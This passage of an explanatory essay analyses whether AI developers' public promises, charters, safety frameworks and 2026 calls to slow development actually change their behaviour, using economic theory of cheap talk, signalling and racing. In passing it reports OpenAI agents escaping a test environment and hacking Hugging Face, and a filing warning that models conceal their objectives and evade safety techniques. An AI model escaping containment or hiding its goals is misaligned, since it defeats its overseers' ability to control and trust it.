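# AI companies' promises of responsible development and their effect on company behaviour

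## Stakeholder value, responsible development and the kinds of promise companies make

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) promise to test their systems for dangerous abilities, hold back releases that are not yet safe and put caution ahead of speed. The industry calls these practices responsible development. The companies also say that the gains from AI will go to everyone. Such statements are public commitments, in which a company says publicly what it will or will not do. The most closely watched ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. People disagree about whether the promises change what these companies do, and part of the disagreement is about what a company is for, a question much older than AI.

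### Two views of what a company is for

The best-known statement of the shareholder view is a newspaper essay by the economist Milton Friedman. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) argues that a corporate executive works for the company's owners and must run the business as they wish, which generally means "to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money: the shareholders' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, the workers' if wages drop. Friedman called this a tax that the executive both imposes and spends without being elected to do so. He also made the practical objections that skill at running a firm does not make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty, and that an executive who persists may lose customers and staff to less scrupulous competitors,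 a worry that comes up constantly in AI.

Friedman's doctrine is less strict about profit than its reputation suggests. It requires an executive to follow the owners' wishes, whatever those are, and Friedman allowed that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school. By the same reasoning, a company that told its investors at the outset that it would give up some profit for safety would not be betraying them.

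R. Edward Freeman, a philosopher who moved into management research, popularised the rival stakeholder view in a 1984 textbook, which grew out of a course he and a colleague had designed for executives at the American telephone company AT&T. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) recalls the definition of a stakeholder as any group or individual that "can affect or is affected by" what the corporation sets out to do. On this view, managers need a strategy for dealing with each stakeholder. Stakeholder value therefore means benefit to everyone a company affects, including workers, users and the public, and not only to its shareholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of major American companies, endorsed the idea in 2019.

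Freeman lists the supposed conflict between shareholders and other stakeholders among the misreadings of his book. He argues that shareholders are stakeholders too, and that the interests of all the groups have to move in the same general direction over time. When they do, a promise to look after the public adds little, because a well-run company would do so for its own benefit. The promise matters when interests conflict, and the expectation that they will align over time gives little guidance to a company that has to decide this month whether to release a model.

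### Why AI developers use stakeholder language

A product can harm people who never bought it, and who therefore can't protect themselves by refusing to buy it. Economists call such harm an externality. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, lists several from AI: racial and gender bias, loss of privacy, use by terrorists and oppressive governments, and, at the extreme, a system more intelligent than people that its makers cannot control. According to the chapter, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that the profit motive could keep such risks in check, so they gave their boards unusual freedom to weigh interests other than the shareholders'.

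Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Time in 2024 that markets handle many things very well, but not the risk that AI models come to act on their own, nor questions of national security or a broken economy. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, described the conflict in commercial terms. A developer earns more the longer it has the best model on the market. Longer testing before launch makes the developer more confident that a model is safe, but leaves less time to sell it while it is the best available.

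Friedman would leave externalities to government. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work the Harvard chapter builds on, answer that regulation never addresses all of them and that some harms are far cheaper to avoid than to undo. For example, it is easier not to burn coal than to remove the smoke from the atmosphere afterwards. The same argument seems to apply well to AI, since a developer cannot recall a model once copies of it have spread. Hart and Zingales want companies to pursue what their shareholders care about, including clean air, and not only a higher share price.

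They also expect companies to move away from that aim, a process they call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company and plans to raise profits by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and make the company dirty first. The drift can also happen without a bidder, because many directors believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

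The Harvard chapter adds the objection that employees with shares and large technology companies that supply computing power are stakeholders too, and they stand to gain from profit as much as any investor. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff brought him back within five days. A company that takes power away from shareholders in the name of stakeholders can therefore still face pressure for profit from the stakeholders with the most leverage.

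### The main developers and their owners

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that arm has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the PBC's directors and can replace them. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Of the investors who have joined since, Amazon put in the most, at $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion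 in November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). It is still a private company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it had to lower its fundraising targets because investors were less interested than it had expected.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a PBC. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and Amazon and Google were large early investors. Its shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Lichtenberg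 (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the five classes of stock was for sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also puts the money the company had raised by then at $141 billion.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funds it from a business built on advertising. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52% of Alphabet's votes, according to a shareholder resolution, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Meta also funds its AI work from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than 61% of its votes, according to a parallel resolution, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta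 (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Elon Musk's xAI has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a direct competitor, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

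On these figures, ordinary outside investors cannot choose the board at any of the five. Hart and Zingales recommended unequal voting shares and boards like those of charitable foundations to protect a founder who wants to keep a company clean. But someone who holds a block of votes can also use it for other aims. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are meant to be mission guardians, meaning people or bodies that investors do not choose and that have the power to put a company's mission ahead of profit. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, while the Foundation's wealth rises with OpenAI's share price. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion after a funding round in early 2026, up from about $130 billion the previous October. OpenAI says this arrangement aligns incentives and pays for philanthropy.

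### Five kinds of promise

Some public commitments are much easier for a company to get out of than others. One kind of commitment is a safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it does when it finds them.

| Kind of promise | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration in a speech | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised a "bold and responsible" approach to AI at the company's developer conference in May 2023 | The speaker, at any time | Nobody |
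| Mission in a charter | Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | The board and the stockholders, by vote | Stockholders with a large enough holding, in court |
| Pledge to a government | Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 | Any signatory can walk away, and a new government can lose interest | No court; officials and the press can embarrass a company that defaults |
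| Safety framework | OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 | The company | The company's own managers and directors, unless a law gives someone else the power |
| Contract or law | A California law of 2025 obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | The legislature; for a contract, the parties to it | The state's attorney general; for a contract, the other party |

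Pichai's phrase is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that a speaker can make and break without penalty. A charter is firmer in one respect, because changing it takes a formal vote, but its content can still leave directors wide discretion. Anthropic's directors have to "balance" the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company materially affects, and the mission. A board that can show it weighed all three has probably done its duty whichever way it decided. Israel told Time that the PBC form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over a neglected mission.

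Safety frameworks can specify exactly which test result calls for which safeguard, but the company that wrote the rule can rewrite it. Other promises may be hard to escape because they are vague. Asking only whether a promise is "binding" misses this difference. The California law matters because it combines the two kinds of promise. The company still writes the rules, but the state can penalise it for ignoring them.

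Contracts can also work against promises of responsible development. Bloomberg reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. No comparable sum is publicly known to depend on how carefully OpenAI pursues those goals.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, concluded that self-regulation, however well intended, will be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives", and that governments must step in. Friedman also thought that elected governments, not executives, should decide how much private profit to give up for public ends.

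### Four questions to ask of a promise

The same test can apply to every company and every kind of promise. It has four parts:

1. Was the promise specific enough to be broken?
2. Did the company have a reason to break it?
3. Did the company do what it promised?
4. Would it have done so anyway?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) "benefits all of humanity", which is so unspecific that almost any product launch is compatible with it. If a company instead promised not to sell any model until it had passed a named test, an outsider with access to the test results could check whether the company had kept its promise. Launch dates, as Israel describes, are the standard reason to break a promise, and the need to keep raising tens of billions of dollars is another. A record of keeping a promise when there was no reason to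 break it is very weak evidence of what a company will do under these pressures.

A company complies with a commitment when it does what it promised. The commitment constrains the company when it makes the company act differently from how it would have acted otherwise. Either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. For example, a developer might promise eight weeks of safety testing before each release when its engineers always need eight weeks to fix ordinary bugs and the safety tests run alongside. It keeps its promise, but the promise doesn't constrain it. A second developer might make the same promise when it would otherwise have tested for two weeks, then stop after five under commercial pressure. It breaks its promise, but still tests for three weeks longer than it would have without one. A scorecard of kept promises would rank the first developer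 above the second.

Friedman wrote in 1970 that social responsibility is frequently "a cloak for actions that are justified on other grounds". His example was a large employer in a small town that pays for local amenities. The employer attracts better recruits, may reduce its wage bill and pilfering, and earns goodwill for spending it would have chosen anyway. An AI company has similar motives for some of its safety work, because business customers do not want a model that leaks their data or helps an intruder.

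The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe how a company would have behaved without its promise. Companies also choose what to promise, and they naturally tend to promise what they already intend to do, so a high rate of compliance may reflect careful drafting more than restraint. Similarly, founders who worry about dangerous AI will tend both to write strict rules and to behave cautiously, and they might have been cautious without the rules. But a promise can also work indirectly, by attracting employees who take it seriously and object when managers want to drop it, and this influence may not be visible to the public.

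No one can observe how a company would have behaved without its promise, so the evidence is indirect. One can compare the company's conduct before and after it made the promise, or with that of a rival that faced the same pressure but made no such promise. Internal documents and testimony sometimes show managers arguing over whether a rule applied, which they would be unlikely to do if the rule didn't constrain them. The evidence is stronger when the company lost money or time by keeping its promise. The timing of revisions can also be informative. If a company loosens a rule just before the rule would have delayed a product, the old wording probably had some force until the revision removed it.

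## What AI companies say in speeches, charters and filings

The wording of a promise is the easiest evidence to get. It shows what a company committed itself to and what it left open, how the words have changed, and whether the company tells investors the same thing as the public. It cannot show whether the speaker meant the promise, or whether anyone at the company acted differently afterwards.

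A complete promise specifies who will benefit, what the company will do, under what condition it will do it, and who will judge whether that condition has been met. AI companies usually say who will benefit, usually humanity, but much less often say who will judge.

### How mission statements have changed

Google set the precedent in 2004, when Larry Page and Sergey Brin took the company public. Their letter to future shareholders had a passage headed "Don't be evil", in which they wrote that shareholders would do better in the long term with a company that "does good things for the world even if we forgo some short term gains". The motto doesn't specify what Google should do or who should judge its conduct. But in the same passage, they also promised that Google would not accept payment for its search results and would label advertisements clearly, which outsiders had some chance of checking.

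In 2018 Google moved its motto, "Don't be evil", from the opening of its code of conduct to the last line. That year it also published a set of AI principles with a list of things it would not build, including weapons, and in February 2025 it deleted the list. The vague motto has therefore lasted longer than the specific list. One company's history proves little, but the pattern is to be expected because a specific promise, unlike most mottos, eventually gets in the way of something the company wants to do.

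OpenAI has reworded its mission more than once in the annual tax returns it files as an American nonprofit. In its early returns, the goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By the return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the financial clause remained. In the return for 2024, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the financial clause, and wrote only that it would ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity".

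OpenAI may have deleted "safely" from its tax return to match the shorter wording already in its 2018 Charter, rather than because it cared less about safety. The loss of the financial clause seems more significant, since only those words set OpenAI apart from an ordinary business.

The Charter also makes a promise that is unusual in the industry. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger. This is a competitor clause, a provision that makes a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do. It specifies a beneficiary, an action and a condition, but no independent judge. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help, so it never has to apply the clause if it thinks its rivals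 are careless.

Anthropic's stated mission has barely changed since 2021. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read copies of the company's certificates of incorporation that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In the 2021 certificate, Anthropic's purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity" instead, and Anthropic used almost the same words in its October 2026 share prospectus. The wording may have lasted because the founders take it seriously, or because it has never stopped them from doing anything. The only action the clause names is building AI, and its only word about how to do so is "responsibly".

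The other large developers have made less firm commitments. In his 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks and careful about what we choose to open source". This is an aspiration, though Meta implicitly reserves the right not to release a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that Microsoft would stop work on a system that threatened to run away from human control. Elon Musk says xAI's aim is to understand the universe, without naming a beneficiary.

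### Three promises compared

Three statements from 2026 differ in how much they promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ends *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* by calling on everyone to use the time before AGI arrives to shape it for the benefit of all humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also promised in that essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

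| Statement | Who benefits | Action | Condition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: "shape this technology for the benefit of all humanity" | All humanity | None specified | None | Nobody |
| Amodei: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Not stated; presumably everyone at risk | Stop | Anthropic ceases to believe that safe AI is possible | Anthropic |
| Amodei: a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" | Not stated; presumably everyone at risk | Wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research | The model "advances the frontier" | Anthropic, perhaps with outside evaluators looking on |

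Hassabis's "we" refers to the world, so the sentence gives Google DeepMind no particular duty. Amodei's promise to stop sounds far stronger because it names the most drastic action a developer could take, but its condition is extremely hard to meet. Anthropic would have to conclude that building AI safely is impossible, not only that its next model is likely to be dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He evidently considers safe AI possible despite a risk of that size.

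It also matters whose belief counts. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. If someone with Lifland's views ran Anthropic, the same sentence might lead them to stop immediately.

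The 14-day wait is a much smaller promise than Hassabis's, but it is much easier to check. An inspector with access to Anthropic's records could tell whether the company had broken it by comparing two dates, whereas it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking Hassabis's promise. However, Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and Amodei calls the arrangement experimental, so the company can drop it without contradicting itself.

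### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

Between June and September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all asked for some means of slowing AI down. Anthropic was the first, calling for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company had disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. The calls gained considerable force from an incident OpenAI revealed in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

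In a proposal published on 14 July, Hassabis calls for the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. It would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had been shown to work, models would legally have to pass them to be sold in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide this, though the natural reading is the standards body itself. He told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

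The plan's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before launch would comply. More importantly, Hassabis makes no promise on Google's behalf. The essay never uses the word "commit" and mentions Google only in his job title at the end. He is proposing rules for everyone, which is reasonable for the head of one company, but Google will not have broken a promise if the standards body is never created.

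In June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay for OpenAI that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In late July Altman told reporters at the Capitol that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", and he said on a podcast that the industry "may have to" do it. None of these phrases includes a threshold or a date for slowing down.

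The June essay does contain a date, but it is for progress in AI, with Altman and Pachocki writing that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The previous autumn, OpenAI had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by the same month, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The softer wording could reflect more caution about automation, or less confidence that OpenAI would manage it in time.

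In September Amodei made the most detailed of the three calls. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
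3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second step depends on the other companies and partly on the law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust rules. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the American government to waive those rules. The third step depends on national governments, above all China's.

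Amodei defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm it. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. With current models, he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. If he is right about that, anyone who joins the coordinated part of the plan would sacrifice very little.

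Altman replied the same day in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same". The promise is definite but gives no date beyond OpenAI having more to share "soon". Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, but this does not commit xAI to anything. Later that month, Hassabis and other AI leaders met King Charles in Scotland, and Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that nobody made any commitments there.

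Apart from the evaluators, these plans for slowing down depend on rivals or governments acting too. The companies have a serious reason for this, since a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of the industry's employees say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to help develop the tools for slowing down together. Amodei signed it, and Altman says OpenAI helped with the wording.

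But a company that does not want to slow down could set the same condition. It can endorse a coordinated slowdown without slowing down itself for as long as coordination fails, and its statements will match those of a company that is sincerely waiting for the others. A company's offers to act alone are therefore more informative. Pachocki came closest to putting restraint before agreement when he wrote in early September that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). However, he did not commit OpenAI to anything. A month later Altman was still taking his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

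The leaders have moved further on who should judge whether a model can be released. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks, including through outside evaluators. Neither request would have given an outsider the power to stop a release. By the end of 2026, Amodei wanted laws requiring audits and embedded evaluators, and an agency that could block unsafe models, as the American aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Hassabis would give the job to a body funded mostly by the industry. Both proposals would take the final decision on a release away from the developer, but making them did not require either chief executive to give up that decision.

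### What investors read

American law lets investors sue over a misleading share prospectus, so a company has more reason there than in an essay to avoid empty boasts and to list every danger its lawyers can think of. OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Anthropic has, and it can be compared directly with what the company's chief executive was telling the public in the same months.

Nolan counts about 94 pages on risk in Anthropic's IPO filing, which runs to roughly 300. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, counts 69,800 words out of 240,000, or about 30%. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives,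 and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded nearly the opposite. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems as routine, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two are probably comparing the filing with different things. Its language is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's September essay, in which he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

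The sharpest contrast concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the October filing presents "closing the loop", which he takes to mean the same thing, as the core of the business plan. He says Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. In November Amodei called for a legal speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The three texts can be reconciled if Anthropic wants AI to do most of the research while people stay in charge of it. That reading depends heavily on the word "full", and someone who read only the essays would not guess how much of the company's commercial future depends on getting close to full recursive self-improvement.

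What a company tells investors is not necessarily truer than what it says elsewhere. Companies write a prospectus to attract investors, who may not want to hear that management will give up revenue. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would accept the evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Less than two weeks after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In that instance, Anthropic acted more cautiously than Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggested.

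Chakravorti, a business school dean, argues instead that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he worked on with the charity Oxfam, which draws on investigations, court cases, press reports and technical papers. Anthropic mentions excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. This is partly because a prospectus exists to tell investors what they might lose. But Anthropic's purpose clause names humanity as the beneficiary, and Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's statements on this describe effort rather than results, and he proposes a separate public statement of the risks that other people bear.

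### Safety as a selling point

The companies also make promises to potential customers and employees. Amodei has been open about this since well before the share sale. In his September essay he wrote that Anthropic set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and he calls the result a race to the top. On this theory, a promise can change the industry even if no court or regulator enforces it, because customers and recruits reward the company that makes it and rivals then copy it.

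Amodei's evidence comes mostly from hiring. He wrote in November that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar happens with customers, but only "sometimes". Amodei calls the practice "X" and doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not it mattered to them. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build very powerful AI in order to lead the race to the top, and that the safety standards at this "top" are still far too low.

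Business customers complicate the theory further. They will pay for a model that behaves reliably for them, but they have less reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits everyone, including a competitor's customers. The two kinds of safety can also have opposite commercial effects. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal may attract recruits, but the company now warns investors that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

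Warnings about danger can also help sell a product. Amodei's long essay of January 2026 opened by saying that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Quartz counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested that the essay also reads as a positioning statement. A chief executive who says that his product may soon outthink Nobel laureates is describing both a hazard and a very desirable product. The warning may still be sincere, and a count of phrases can't show whether it is.

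If the race to the top works as Amodei describes, it also makes the effect of a promise harder to measure. If Anthropic adopted a practice because of a promise and OpenAI copied it to keep its recruits, the two companies would then behave alike. Anyone comparing them might conclude that the promise had made no difference, when it had changed them both. Altman's same-day agreement to match the evaluators could be an example, though he may already have been planning it, since he said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

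## What economic theory and laboratory experiments predict about promises

Amodei's race to the top works only if customers and recruits believe what a company promises. Economists have studied when a promise should be believed and when a company gains by keeping one.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and tied hands

A developer knows far more than outsiders do about how dangerous its models are and how careful it intends to be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a general version of this situation, in which a well-informed sender passes a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender is free to lie, and the message affects the two sides only through the receiver's action. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

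Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a government decides how strictly to regulate it. If the developer wants slightly looser rules than the government does, it will understate any exact figure, and the government will learn to ignore exact figures. The developer can still credibly say "low" or "high", provided that a false "low" would bring rules looser than it wants. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but its message is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. So a developer's assurances should be most believable where its interests match the public's, as with a model that leaks customers' data, and least believable on how fast it is willing to develop AI.

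A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Signing it is close to cheap talk, but not quite, because an audit might turn up something embarrassing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Most company promises probably fall in between.

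A costly signal is more informative than cheap talk if the cost depends on who sends it. Spence (1973) made this idea famous in *Job Market Signaling* with the example of employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. If able people find education less of a burden, employers can use a degree to identify them even if it taught them nothing useful. An AI company might send a similar signal by letting outside evaluators in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for care is worth $1 billion to any developer, and that evaluators cost a careful developer $0.2 billion in delays but a careless one $1.5 billion, because they find much more to fix. Only the careful developer gains by inviting them. An essay about safety costs both developers about the same, so outsiders cannot use it to distinguish between them.

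However, a signal can be perfectly informative without constraining anyone. The careful developer in this example was careful before the evaluators arrived.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how a promise can change later behaviour if whoever makes it gives up the option of breaking it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A developer could place $5 billion with a trustee who must give the money away if the company releases a model that has not passed a named test. It could also give an outside body a veto over releases. Legal penalties work in much the same way, and all these arrangements still bind a company after its managers have changed their minds.

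### When a reputation is worth more than a breach

Few AI promises bind a company in this way. But a company that breaks its word may lose customers, recruits and political goodwill, and fear of this can be enough to make it keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

Suppose that breaking a promise brings a single gain, *g*. If outsiders notice, the company loses *L* in every following year, and the chance that they notice is *p*. Companies value future money less than present money, so economists multiply each year's delay by a discount factor, *d*, between 0 and 1. The loss next year counts as *dL* today, the loss the year after as *d²L*, and so on. These add up to *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The company therefore keeps its promise if

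*g* ≤ *p* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The figures in this table are invented, and the money is in billions of dollars.

| Situation | *g* | *L* | *p* | *d* | Expected loss | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders are sure to notice | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Outsiders have an even chance of noticing | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 | No |
| A rival's advance makes the breach more tempting | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | No |
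| The company's reputation has a 10% chance each year of ceasing to matter | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.13 | No |

With the gain and losses in the first row, the company keeps its promise only if the chance of detection is at least two in three. Secrecy lowers that chance. So does vague wording, because outsiders who know exactly what a company did may still disagree about whether it broke its promise. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar probability in a model of a race between two teams. If a team is caught ignoring safety precautions, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from the market in that round. Real customers may be more forgiving, particularly if every other supplier ignores the same precautions.

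The third row shows a problem for any company in a close race. The promise, detection and penalty are the same as in the first row, and the company is no less honest, but a rival's progress has made breaking the promise worthwhile. The last row might describe a company that could be sold, or one that could lose its market to a competitor no matter what the company does.

In the extreme case, a company believes that whoever builds AGI first will have a permanent lead. It would then gain enormously from breaking a promise, and it may expect to need nobody's goodwill afterwards. Concern for its reputation would therefore constrain it least in the situation that promises about AGI are meant for.

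A company can also avoid the loss by rewriting its promise before it acts. It then gets the gain, while outsiders argue about whether it broke the promise. However, *L* depends partly on the company's own choices. A company that uses a reputation for safety to recruit staff and sell products has more to lose from a scandal than one that never mentioned safety, so even vague talk can increase the loss from a later breach.

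### Why one company may not slow down alone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

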